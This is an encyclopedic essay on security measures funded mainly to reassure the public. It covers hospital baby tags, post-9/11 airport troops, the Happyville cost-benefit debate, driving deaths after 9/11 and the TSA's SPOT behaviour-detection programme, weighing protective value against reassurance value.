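# Safety measures justified by public reassurance rather than measured effectiveness

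## Feeling safe and being safe

Governments, hospitals and companies pay for many measures whose stated purpose is to protect people. Such a measure can lower the chance or severity of harm, and it can lower people's fear of harm. These effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Some programmes keep their funding mainly because they calm the public, while their effect on the danger itself is small, unknown or unpublished. The best-known name for this pattern is security theatre, a term that the American security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced in 2003. Critics have since applied it to airport procedures such as shoe removal and to many other measures. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a related term, safetywashing, for presenting work or products as contributing more to safety than they do.

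*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a visit to friends and their newborn in a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag (RFID) that would set off an alarm if the baby was taken through the ward's doors. Schneier calculated that a baby had a 1-in-375,000 chance of being abducted, based on about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years and some 4 million births a year. The infant mortality rate was 1 in 145. He concluded that hospitals used the bracelets mainly to reassure mothers, whose babies doctors kept taking away for tests, and that the bracelets did this cheaply.

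His figure probably overstates the danger that the bracelets address. Campus Safety's *Zero Baby Kidnappings From Healthcare Facilities Reported for 2005* (2006) gives 237 abductions since 1983, only 119 of them in healthcare facilities, so the hospital risk was nearer 1 in 750,000. Hospital cases had also fallen, from 11 in 1991 to none in 2005. Schneier credited hospital education programmes for the decline, but the bracelets may have contributed too, since the counts cannot separate the two effects. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *Analysis of Infant Abduction Trends* (2025), which the Center says is not a scientific study, lists 92 hospital cases with a known impersonation, and in 66 of them the abductor posed as a nurse or other health worker. Busy staff might let such a person through, but the bracelet would still trigger the door sensor. So the bracelets may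 well protect babies a little, whatever the reason for buying them.

### Four combinations

Safety and the feeling of safety both come in degrees, but a person can broadly be safe or unsafe and can feel either way, which gives four cases. The philosopher Jonathan Herington describes three of them in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (2019), in which three women have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthday. Ava's scan shows a defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her in any given year, and her doctors tell her, so she is unsafe and feels unsafe. Bao has the same defect, but her scan comes back clear because of a laboratory mix-up, so she is unsafe but feels safe. Carol is healthy and knows it, so she is safe and feels safe. The fourth case, someone who is safe but feels unsafe, is the anxious parent on Schneier's ward.

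Herington also divides feeling safe into a belief about the odds and a sense of calm. The two do not always match, since someone with an anxiety disorder may fully believe that she is safe and still not feel calm. A safety measure can therefore affect one more than the other. A table of accident rates affects belief, if it affects anything, whereas a soldier by the checkpoint probably affects calm more than belief.

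Schneier (2008) argued in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people notice a gap between feeling safe and being safe when they have enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion and emotion does not cloud the issue too much. If a salesman offers a useless burglar alarm, people will soon see from crime rates that it doesn't work. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before or after adopting a national antiterrorism system, nobody can tell whether the system worked. The security engineer Ross Anderson made a similar point in *Science Versus Theatre*, an essay for Edge, arguing that appearance can be easier to manage than reality where risks are hard to measure. Critics face the same shortage of evidence. When a danger is rare, a measure's successes are hard to see as well as its failures, so someone who calls the measure theatre may have no more data than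 the officials who defend it.

### What "theatre" has meant

Popik's *Security Theater* traces the term's original definition to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), which described countermeasures that provide "the feeling of security instead of the reality" and called them "palliative at best". By 2007 Schneier saw some value in security theatre when people feel less safe than they are, because it can bring the feeling into line with the reality. He still thought that its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits, that too much of it makes people feel safer than they are, and that politicians and corporations mostly use it to avoid the hard work of making anyone safer.

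Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, welcomed Schneier's change of view after hearing him speak at a conference, but still called security theatre "a kind of fraud". He also reported an objection from the audience that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it.

Schneier never quite settled whether security theatre is defined by its effect or its purpose. The 2003 definition is based on effect, since the measure gives no real security. The 2007 essay is based on purpose, describing security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* returns to effect, as does *Rational Astrologies and Security* (2025), by John Kelsey and Schneier, where theatre achieves "little or nothing". A measure can meet one definition but not the other, because one designed only to reassure people may happen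 to protect them, and one designed to protect them may do no good. Schneier's own usage shifts between the two. In a 2022 essay among his blog's *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, he argued that easily forged Covid vaccine cards did real good because most people would not cheat, then ended by saying how much safer "that security theater" had made him feel in New York restaurants.

### Three questions

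A reassurance measure is a protective measure whose funders keep paying for it mainly because it sustains public confidence. To identify one, it helps to consider that reason separately from the measure's official purpose and its measured effect on the danger. The official purpose is protection, perhaps with reassurance as well. Studies may find that the measure reduces the danger or that it has little or no effect, or there may be no studies. Only a finding of little or no effect would justify calling the measure "theatre" in the word's 2003 sense.

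| Kind of measure | Official purpose | Why the payer pays | Measured effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance measure | Protection | Public confidence | Open: good, poor or missing |
| Sincere measure that fails | Protection | Protection | Little or none |
| Untested measure | Protection | Any reason | None available |
| Bluff that deters | Protection | Attackers will believe it | Possibly substantial |
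| Symbolic gesture | No protection claimed | Expression, solidarity | Beside the point |

The American ban on cigarette lighters aboard aircraft looks like a sincere failure. According to a 2007 news report that Popik reproduces, the authorities found that the ban did little for safety and relaxed it, as a funder would if it had paid for the ban to protect people. The head of the Transportation Security Administration nevertheless called the ban "security theater". In August 2026, Schneier's blog discussed an untested measure, clothing whose patterns supposedly confuse facial recognition. Schneier objected that without serious testing there was no reason to trust it. The article he quoted noted that some people wear such clothes as a visible sign of resistance. For those buyers the shirt is a symbolic gesture, which would keep its meaning even if the clothing failed a test. An untested measure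 may also be a reassurance measure, as the table allows.

The question about funding is the hardest to answer, because motives mix and few people write them down. One test is whether the payer would stop after seeing evidence that the measure does not protect people, or after seeing evidence that the public no longer worries. Some measures also serve motives other than protection and public confidence. Schneier pointed out that the hospital bracelets also guard against lawsuits, since a hospital without them would face a weeping mother in front of a jury. Kelsey and Schneier call such cases "rational astrology", a term they take from the writer Randy Waldman. It refers to something that people treat as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, when there is little evidence that it does. Security agencies keep using lie detectors because they need some answer to the problem of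 bad employees. Companies enforce password rules that a manager can easily defend, and they require antivirus software because they always have. These measures mostly shield the people who chose them from blame, and the public may never have heard of them.

### Drug packaging, airport soldiers and a dummy camera

Tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines spread in the United States in the 1980s, after the Tylenol poisonings of 1982. Its official purpose is to protect customers. Schneier judged it largely security theatre, because a poisoner can push a syringe through the seal or replace the seal well enough to fool an unwary customer. But he thought it had done good by bringing exaggerated public fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. Glaskowsky agreed that such seals add little real security.

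The syringe argument establishes only that a determined poisoner can defeat the seal. How much protection the seal gives depends on how many would-be poisoners are that determined and careful. Schneier reasons this way about the vaccine cards, and in a 2018 essay on airports he wrote that even basic security will deter or detect amateurs. Settling the matter would require counts of tampering before and after the seals were introduced, and neither he nor Glaskowsky gives any. Schneier's claim that manufacturers paid for the seals chiefly to restore confidence is plausible, but it is an inference. Packaging may be a reassurance measure, but these arguments do not establish that it is theatre.

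American officials said they put soldiers in airports after the attacks of September 2001 to reassure the public. In *Remarks to Airline Employees in Chicago, Illinois*, Bush (2001) announced on 27 September that the federal government would pay state governors to post troops of the National Guard, the states' part-time reserve force, at airport checkpoints. He said "visible security measures" would let travellers know the government was serious, and called restoring public confidence in the airlines one of the nation's great goals. Williams (2002) reported in *Guardsmen Help America Regain Confidence After 9-11* that more than 7,000 guardsmen went to 434 airports, and quoted a senior Defense Department official who told him, "We needed to reassure the American public."

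Schneier wrote that these troops had no bullets in their guns, and in 2025 he and Kelsey described them as unarmed. Reports from the time are more mixed. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Troops Posted at LAX, S.F. Airport* (2001) that guardsmen at Los Angeles carried M-16 rifles with the magazines out, on the orders of the federal aviation regulator. In *Airport soldiers' guns were unloaded*, Gelbart (2002) found that soldiers in New York and Pennsylvania also carried unloaded weapons, with those in Pennsylvania wearing empty pistols and keeping the magazines on their belts. But when her newspaper, the Philadelphia Inquirer, surveyed the states with the busiest airports, twelve said that their soldiers' weapons were loaded and five declined to comment.

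A soldier with an unloaded gun may still provide some protection. A former airline security director told Gelbart that unloaded weapons were "ridiculous", since attackers would kill the soldiers before they could load. John Reppert, a retired general, disagreed in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A., S.F. Airports to Get National Guard*. He said it might be wise to leave the magazines out, because rifle rounds ricochet and firing them in a terminal could do more harm than good. The soldiers might also have helped watch the checkpoint, though Schneier doubted that they had the training even for that. They might also have deterred an attacker who could not tell an empty rifle from a loaded one. None of these accounts includes measurements of such effects.

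The evidence that the troops reassured passengers is only slightly better. Some passengers at Los Angeles welcomed them, but a salesman called them "cosmetic", and at San Francisco an English businessman said the sight reminded him of Belfast. At an airport in nearby Orange County, passengers appreciated the soldiers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Deployed at O.C. Airport* (2001) reported that their concerns about flying did not seem to change. The deployment is classed as a reassurance measure because the people who ordered it described it that way, and its effects on both safety and public confidence remain unknown.

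A dummy camera, an empty housing with a blinking light, protects only by changing what people believe. A shopkeeper might install one as a bluff, so that thieves think he is recording them. If they stay away, the protection is real, because deterrence requires only that a would-be attacker expects to fail or be caught. A landlord might install the same device in a stairwell because tenants have complained that they feel unsafe and a working system costs too much. His camera is a reassurance measure, though it may also deter burglars. The classification therefore depends on both the measure and the reasons for funding it.

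### Two quantities

These cases call for two separate accounts. Protective value is the reduction in expected harm that a measure causes, compared with what would have happened without it:

*protective value = expected harm without the measure − expected harm with it*

where expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened is easy to get wrong. A low rate of hospital abductions today does not show that bracelets are useless, because the bracelets may be one reason why the rate is low. An earlier, worse year gives a rough ceiling instead. If hospitals without tags would still lose 11 babies a year, as they did in 1991, then flawless tags in every ward would prevent 11 abductions among some 4 million births. Severity matters as well: of the 119 babies in the hospital count, searchers located all but five.

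Reassurance value is the benefit a measure provides by reducing fear and harmful avoidance. The definition includes avoidance because frightened people change what they do. Schneier notes that people fear flying more than driving, although driving kills about 35,000 Americans a year. If soldiers at a checkpoint reassure a nervous traveller enough that she flies instead of making a long drive, any life this saves counts towards reassurance value, because the measure worked by easing her fear. If the soldiers deter an attacker, the benefit counts as protective value. This distinction avoids counting the same life twice.

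A measure's protective value and reassurance value can each be positive, zero or negative. A rifle that goes off in a crowded terminal has negative protective value, and so does a patterned shirt if its wearer walks past cameras he would otherwise have avoided. Reassurance value is negative when a measure frightens people. *When the "Laws of Fear" Do Not Apply* reports that many security analysts expect counterterrorism in general to make people feel less safe by reminding them of threats.

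Some philosophers think protection has a further benefit, because being safe is good for a person even if she never feels it and no harm ever comes. In Herington's story, Ava, Bao and Carol live outwardly identical lives and all die in a car accident at forty, so the heart defect never harms anyone. Claire Finkelstein's view implies that Bao's life was still worse than Carol's, because people want to be free of risk and Bao's condition frustrated that desire. Stephen John argues that grave risks to a person's vital needs undermine her capacity to make reasonable plans. Herington rejects both arguments. He finds it implausible that a desire can benefit someone who never learns it was satisfied, and he thinks planning requires the belief that one is secure, whether or not the belief is true. On his account, only belief and calm contribute directly to well-being. This does not by itself justify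 reassuring people while leaving the danger in place, because Herington is judging lives after they have ended. He grants that beforehand anyone has strong reason to prefer Carol's life to Bao's, and decisions about whether to fund a protective measure have to be made beforehand.

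## Whether calming the public counts as a benefit

An official deciding whether to fund a reassurance measure needs some idea of how much public calm is worth. Economists have long debated this using an imaginary town whose residents are terrified of something that almost certainly does them no harm.

### Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asks the reader to play Director of Environmental Protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a naturally occurring substance, and every resident believes it may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. They insist on a very expensive treatment system, and the Director knows that each of them is willing to pay $1,000 a year for it. But the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for an activist group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have found no sign that the substance causes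 cancer, even at much higher doses. They say nobody could ever prove it harmless, but each would stake a professional reputation on its being so. The Director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents remain unconvinced and frightened because they distrust all government officials.

Portney then asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance, leaving aside the cost of the system, are $1,000,000, zero or some number in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to get it. By that measure, the benefit to 1,000 residents willing to pay $1,000 each is $1,000,000. Someone who counts only disease would answer zero, because removing a harmless substance prevents no cancer. The treatment has practically no protective value, so any benefit must be reassurance value.

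In his second question, Portney supposes that industry put the substance in the water and that somebody has sued the polluter. The $1,000 figure now comes from a contingent valuation study, a survey that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. The assessors still find no evidence of harm. He asks readers who answered $1,000,000 whether they would also support $1,000,000 a year in damages.

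If calming the public counts as a benefit, consistency seems to require that polluters pay for alarming it. If removing a feared substance makes residents $1,000,000 better off, then putting it there made them $1,000,000 worse off, and courts commonly make whoever caused a loss pay for it. But the polluter's bill would depend on its neighbours' state of mind, and a factory that released the same substance beside a more trusting town would owe nothing. Anyone who finds this unfair has to explain why the same loss can justify public spending but not a claim for damages.

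Someone could refuse the damages and still hold that the benefit is $1,000,000, for two reasons. Damages depend on who is responsible for a loss as well as on its size, and the residents stay frightened because they distrust officials, which is hardly the polluter's doing. Portney also replaced a known fact about what people would pay with a survey estimate, which might be wrong. But anyone who takes this position still needs a reason to think that the $1,000 measures a harm.

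### The case for the full million

The argument for counting the whole sum as a benefit has three premises: fear is a real harm, the sum people are willing to pay to relieve it measures that harm, and government should use citizens' valuations rather than officials'.

Few people reject the first premise outright. A resident who lies awake worrying about her tap water suffers whether or not the water is dangerous, and on Herington's account calm contributes directly to well-being. The usual objection is that officials should correct a mistaken fear rather than pay to accommodate it. That is a good reason to look for a cheaper remedy, but people still suffer while the fear lasts, and in Happyville attempts to correct it have already failed.

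The second premise is weaker. The residents offer $1,000 to get rid of something they think causes cancer, so the sum may mostly reflect how large they imagine the cancer risk to be. A resident who believed the same thing but did not worry about it might offer just as much. A regulator who treated her $1,000 as a measure of fear would credit the treatment with relieving distress she never felt. *Heterogeneity in Values of Morbidity Risks from Drinking Water*, which studies real water supplies, reports that the value people place on safer water varies with their fears, past bad experiences and beliefs about the risk, and rises with the amount they drink. These are all reasonable influences on the value, but the resulting figure does not isolate fear.

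Factors unrelated to benefit can also affect survey answers. Baron and Maxwell (1996), in *Cost of public goods affects willingness to pay for them*, gave people information about public goods, mostly forms of risk reduction, and asked what they would pay. Cost affected the answers even when the subjects judged that it made no difference to the benefit. Mentioning past spending or describing how the good would be provided was enough to produce this effect. Happyville's residents want a very expensive system, and its expense alone could affect their survey answers.

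Opinion on the third premise splits between the groups that Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, calls populists and technocrats. Populists distrust experts and think a democratic government should respond to what its citizens actually fear. Technocrats think it should follow the evidence and educate people who have the facts wrong. Sunstein, a legal scholar, mostly sides with the technocrats, drawing largely on the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic. In one study, researchers told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. People overestimated heavily publicised causes such as tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein attributes these errors partly to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely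 something is from how easily an example comes to mind.

Such mistakes affect how public money is spent. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries about health risks with its own experts' judgments. The public's top five included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, but the experts didn't think either deserved a high level of concern. The experts ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution highly, while the public ranked them last. The agency noted with evident concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list. If people die of radon because the money was spent on waste sites, then serving citizens' valuations has led to the deaths of some of those citizens.

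Slovic draws a more populist lesson from his own findings. He credits ordinary people with a "rival rationality", because he thinks there is more to a risk than numbers. This is a fair reply when people know the death toll and object to something else about a danger, such as who has to bear it. It helps less in Happyville, where the residents and the assessors disagree about whether a substance causes cancer. The residents want to avoid cancer, and the treatment won't help them do that. Sunstein's argument is therefore a strong reason to reject the $1,000,000, but it doesn't show that the benefit is zero, because the residents' anxiety is real.

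### Pricing fear by the day

The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed in 2004 that regulators count the anxiety without accepting the mistaken belief behind it. Regulators already put a money value on minor ailments such as headaches and coughs by predicting how many days of the ailment a rule will prevent and multiplying by a standard price per day. Adler would do the same for fear, using a unit called the fear-day and setting its price through interviews, ideally with people who are calm when they answer.

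Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of Happyville's 1,000 residents spends 100 anxious days a year worrying about the water, and that interviews put the price of an anxious day at $5:

*1,000 residents × 100 days × $5 = $500,000 a year*

The treatment provides the full benefit only if it ends all the worry. If each resident still worried on 40 days a year, the benefit would be 1,000 × 60 × $5, or $300,000.

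Adler's method can rank projects in the opposite order from the residents' own valuations, even though the $500,000 falls between the two obvious answers. In a second hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the water actually kills one resident every ten years on average, but nobody has noticed. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, cleaning that water is worth $1 million a year.

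| Town | Benefit by residents' beliefs | Benefit by actual deaths | Benefit by actual deaths plus fear-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happyville: frightened, harmless water | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Second town: calm, deadly water | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A regulator who set policy by perceived risk would clean the harmless water instead of the deadly water. Adler's method still uses the experts' estimate of how many deaths each project prevents, and counts fear as a separate cost with its own monetary value. He rejects placing a higher value on preventing each death from a hazard that people dread.

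Adler acknowledges that counting fear takes time and money, so he would have agencies do it only where the expected benefits of counting justify the effort. Setting a price per day of fear is harder, because he relies on interviews of the kind that Baron and Maxwell found to be sensitive to irrelevant information. Portney's lawsuit also remains a problem, though the sum is smaller, because a consistent regulator must still say whether the polluter owes $500,000.

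### The paternalist's reason to clean the water

Fear-days measure only the experience of fear. Fear also affects what people do, so even an official who gives no weight to feelings may have a reason to pay for measures that reassure the public.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two well-meaning directors. The populist maximises welfare as calculated from the citizens' pessimistic beliefs about the water, and under certain conditions he invests in cleaning it. The paternalist calculates welfare from his own belief that the water is fine, but they find that he may also invest, because he has to take account of how citizens respond to regulation.

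For example, the residents might respond to their fear by buying bottled water. The paternalist believes they are paying for protection they don't need, but he has failed to persuade them of this. If he installs the treatment system, they will believe the tap water is safe and go back to drinking it. He counts the money they save as a real gain, even though the system has removed nothing harmful. He should build the system if this gain exceeds its cost.

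The Center for Public Integrity's *How distrust in government leads to civic engagement* puts tap water at about a penny a gallon and bottled water at $2 to $3. A resident who drinks half a gallon of bottled water a day at $2.50 a gallon spends about $454 a year more than she would on tap water, which comes to $454,000 for the town. On these figures, the paternalist would build a system costing $300,000 a year but refuse one costing $600,000, while the populist would accept either. If the residents kept worrying while they drank bottled water, the paternalist could add their fear-days to his total. He could not also add the $1,000,000 the residents would pay, because that amount already includes the savings and the relief.

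The argument depends on two assumptions about behaviour. The first is that worried residents stop drinking tap water, since those who kept drinking it would save nothing when the treatment arrived. The second is that residents trust the treatment, which is a little odd given that they don't believe officials. Portney makes this plausible by having the residents demand the system themselves, but a real public that distrusts its government might distrust the new equipment too.

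Other economists' models reach similar conclusions. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* argues that a government concerned with people's welfare should consider both, since mistaken beliefs cause mental suffering and lead to poor choices. According to *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, the right change in policy often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they worry too much or too little. A town that wrongly trusted its water would also make bad choices.

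### Road deaths after September 2001

Avoiding a feared danger can waste money, as when people buy bottled water, and it can kill people if the alternative is riskier. The best-known evidence concerns Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) had no record of who had chosen to drive because of the September 11 attacks, so he looked for a fall in flying, a sudden and temporary rise in driving, and a rise in fatal crashes over the same period. Compared with the same months in 2000, passengers flew 20 percent fewer miles in October 2001, 17 percent fewer in November and 12 percent fewer in December. Driving rose, with the largest initial increase on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long journeys.

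| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Change on rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes for each month in 1996–2000 as his baseline and added nine a month, because the 2001 figures were already slightly higher before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in every month from October 2001 to September 2002, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes (256). Gigerenzer stresses that this is an estimate, because a non-experimental study cannot rule out every other explanation.

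His driving figures support his account less well than his crash figures do. Each percentage compares a period with the year before, so the 0.5 percent rise after September 2002 came on top of the previous year's jump. He takes this slowdown as a return to normal, but Americans were still driving more than the old trend would predict, even though fatal crashes had gone back to their baseline. From April 2002, driving also grew more slowly on rural interstates than on roads in general, although many of the extra deaths came after that.

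The size of the toll also depends on the baseline. Gigerenzer's method gives 317 extra fatal crashes for the last three months of 2001. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, instead used the trend between 2000 and 2001. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) gives their result as 1,018 more deaths than expected in the same three months, roughly three times Gigerenzer's figure. But local roads had the largest increase, 45 percent of the total, and people who drive instead of flying do most of that driving on highways.

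Gigerenzer's first study of the question, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, covered only those three months and put the toll at 353. A reply, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, objected that the study's design could not test his hypothesis. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals. National figures can show that flying fell and road deaths rose, but not whether the people who died had given up flights.

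Stress is a rival explanation, because shaken people may drive badly on their ordinary journeys. Deaths per mile driven did rise in the last three months of 2001, by 4.2 percent nationally and 10.7 percent in the Northeast. But driving increased most in states with plenty of highway per inhabitant, and deaths tended to rise more where driving had increased more, as one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. Stress and the switch from flying probably both played a part. Making airports feel safe might get nervous flyers off the highway, but it would do little for distracted commuters.

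The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated a larger total in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*. After controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions, they attributed 344 deaths a month in late 2001, and about 2,170 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. Their estimate has varied between versions, from 1,200 deaths as reported in the Cornell Daily Sun (2005) to as many as 2,300 in the journal article. Blalock told the newspaper that people were either afraid to fly or put off by "the security hassles". If the hassles were to blame, some of the measures meant to restore confidence in flying led people to drive instead.

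### Did airport security bring passengers back?

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, used a sample of one in ten domestic airline tickets from 1999 to 2003 to measure the net effect of two visible security changes on passenger numbers. The changes were the screening of all checked bags and the replacement of private passenger screeners with federal ones. More security could have attracted passengers by raising their confidence or driven them away by wasting their time.

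Airports introduced the changes on different dates. John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, for example, began screening bags in the last quarter of 2002, while Atlanta's airport did not. The researchers could subtract the change in passenger numbers at Atlanta from the change at Kennedy to remove the effect of anything that influenced air travel everywhere. They also compared passengers starting their journeys at an airport with those changing planes there. Both groups took the same flights, but only the first had to go through security.

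Baggage screening cut the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports, but did not reduce the number changing planes. The drop was larger on short trips, where driving is a realistic alternative, and changes in ticket prices or schedules did not explain it. Federal passenger screeners made little difference. By a rough calculation, the airlines lost $1.1 billion in revenue and the switch to driving probably killed more than 100 people.

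Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, cites other writers' larger estimate that airport delays and costs cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. The two figures may cover different lengths of time, and neither comes from counting people known to have switched from flying to driving.

Screening may have made some people feel safer even though the ticket data show a net loss of passengers. In a 2004 poll, 59 percent of people said they felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones. That relief may have been real, which would count as fewer fear-days, but federal screeners had no clear effect on how many people flew. An official who hopes reassurance will save lives by getting people to fly instead of drive needs evidence about bookings as well as opinion polls.

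The evidence on the National Guard troops at airports has the same gap. People kept avoiding flights after the troops arrived, and nobody can tell how many more would have done so without them.

Fear of an attack does not always lead to more deaths on the road. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but highway traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and because decades of terrorism had made its people less easily shaken. Whatever the reason, reassuring Spanish rail passengers would have saved few lives on the road. An estimate of how many lives calming the public might save in one country, or about one danger, cannot be applied to another unless we know what people do there when they are afraid.

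### Cheaper ways to calm people

Even if calm is worth $500,000 a year to a town, the most obvious way to provide it may not be the best. Suppose that Happyville's treatment system costs $400,000 a year and ends all the worry, for a net benefit of $100,000. An information campaign costs $50,000 and removes 40 anxious days for each resident. Those days are worth $200,000, so the campaign has a larger net benefit, $150,000, although it calms people less. After the campaign, the treatment could relieve only the remaining $300,000 worth of fear, which is less than the $400,000 it costs.

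Portney rules this option out by stipulating that the residents will never be persuaded, but officials elsewhere have to find out whether people can be convinced. Gigerenzer recommends telling people that driving about a dozen miles carries the same risk of death as one nonstop flight, which he thinks would be easier and cheaper than trying to prevent every attack. He concedes that facts won't change everyone's behaviour, and he did not test the message. *Risk perception learning and willingness to pay to reduce heart disease risk* offers some encouragement, reporting that people given information about their risk revised their estimates broadly as probability theory recommends. But heart disease is a familiar danger, and people may be less receptive after a terrorist attack or when they distrust the source.

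Distrust of that kind takes a long time to repair. According to an L&S Magazine piece about University of Wisconsin researcher Manny Teodoro, Americans lost trust in tap water over decades, and restoring it will probably take as long. An official with a frightened public this year may therefore have a case for a quick reassurance measure while the slower work of rebuilding trust goes on.

Money spent on reassuring the public could instead go to a measure that protects people. *Heterogeneity in Values of Morbidity Risks from Drinking Water* puts an American's annual risk of acute stomach illness from drinking water at about 1 in 20. At that rate, a town the size of Happyville would have about 50 cases a year, and a system that prevented some of them might also ease the residents' other worries. At airports, officials could reduce the inconvenience that drives passengers away. By the end of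 2003, seven American airports were screening checked bags out of passengers' sight, which took none of the passengers' time.

If calm is the only benefit, the cheapest option in Happyville would be a fake treatment system. An empty building with a humming pump would calm residents as much as a real system, for as long as they believed in it. Whether officials may hide that it is fake is a separate question from what it costs. A full comparison would also have to subtract any harm from people growing careless once they feel safe.

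### Selling relief from a fear one has caused

Counting relief as a benefit gives some people a reason to frighten others. L&S Magazine reports that American sales of bottled water passed $40 billion in 2023, almost half the revenue of the country's public water utilities, and Teodoro calls the industry's advertising "a cynical appeal to fear". Officials can be tempted too if public alarm brings them larger budgets. Frightening people is not difficult. Sunstein observes that one vivid example will do far more than statistics to make them worry about a risk. Adler considered the danger that putting a price on fear would encourage people who profit from it, but he thought the concern overblown.

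Counting costs and benefits from before the scare solves part of the problem. Suppose an agency's misleading campaign gives Happyville's residents their 100 anxious days each, and the agency then spends $400,000 on a system that ends them. The residents are no calmer than they were before the campaign, and they are $400,000 poorer. But an analysis that starts at the height of the scare would credit the system with $500,000 of relief, which makes it appear to be worth more than it cost.

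This way of counting should not be used to condemn every official who frightens the public. A truthful warning about radon also causes anxiety, but it is worth giving if it leads people to protect themselves. Telling such a warning from a scare requires knowing how large the danger is and how much the proposed remedy would reduce it.

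## How protective value is measured

Nobody can observe the same airport on the same day with and without a security measure, so researchers must estimate its protective value indirectly. American aviation security has a long public record of such attempts. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spends roughly $7 billion a year on aviation security, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has been asking for years what the money achieves.

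The estimates come from four main methods:

| Method | What it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study | Whether the signs a measure relies on really distinguish dangerous people or objects | Whether staff apply them properly, and whether any attackers come |
| Outcome comparison | Whether harm, or a stand-in for harm, is lower where the measure operates | Other differences between the places or periods compared |
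| Covert test | How often a working measure misses a planted threat | How real attackers behave, and how many stay away |
| Break-even analysis | How often attacks must occur for the measure to be worth its cost | Whether the assumed effectiveness is right |

### Behaviour detection

The best-documented validation effort concerns the TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. Its officers worked in pairs at checkpoints and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. A passenger whose score passed a threshold had a pat-down, a bag search and an informal interview, which together took 13 minutes on average. If the score rose further, or if the officers found something like a fake document, they called the police.

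TSA deployed SPOT, a programme in which officers watch airport passengers for signs that they are dangerous, nationally before anyone had established that this could identify dangerous passengers. Its pilot in New England in 2003 and 2004 examined only whether airports could run the programme. By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 SPOT officers at 176 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) puts the programme's cost at about $900 million since 2007.

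To assess whether people can detect lies from behaviour, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which pooled the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People judging whether someone was lying were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A 2006 meta-analysis found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it.

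Accuracy of 54 percent is of little use at an airport, because almost no passengers are attackers. Suppose an observer correctly judges 54 percent of attackers and 54 percent of everyone else. With one attacker among a million ordinary passengers, she would wrongly flag 460,000 people and still have a 46 percent chance of missing the attacker. SPOT's points system flagged far fewer passengers, but raising the threshold for flagging also lets more attackers through, unless the signs distinguish them from nervous travellers.

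Experiments on lying may understate how well SPOT could work, because someone planning to destroy an aircraft has much more at stake than a participant and may show it more. However, there was little research on detecting hostile intent to support this. A 2008 study for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, found no scientific evidence that observers could infer people's intentions from physical signs of fear or nervousness. The validation evidence therefore gave TSA no good reason to think SPOT worked, although it could not rule out that the programme had stopped someone.

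### SPOT against random selection

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, had paid for its own study, published in April 2011. At 43 airports, officers picked some passengers for extra screening by SPOT's rules and others at random, and researchers compared the results for 23,265 SPOT selections and 71,589 random ones. The researchers did not expect to find enough terrorists to count, so they counted "high-risk" outcomes such as fake documents, serious prohibited or illegal items, and arrests. SPOT produced substantially more of these than random selection did.

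GAO judged the comparison inconclusive. Officers knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the SPOT selections more thoroughly. The study began with 24 airports, then added one after three months and 18 others after more than seven months, although the mix of passengers changes over the year. DHS's report acknowledged that some officers might not have followed the rules for random selection. Its science directorate nevertheless considered these limitations minimal and the results reliable.

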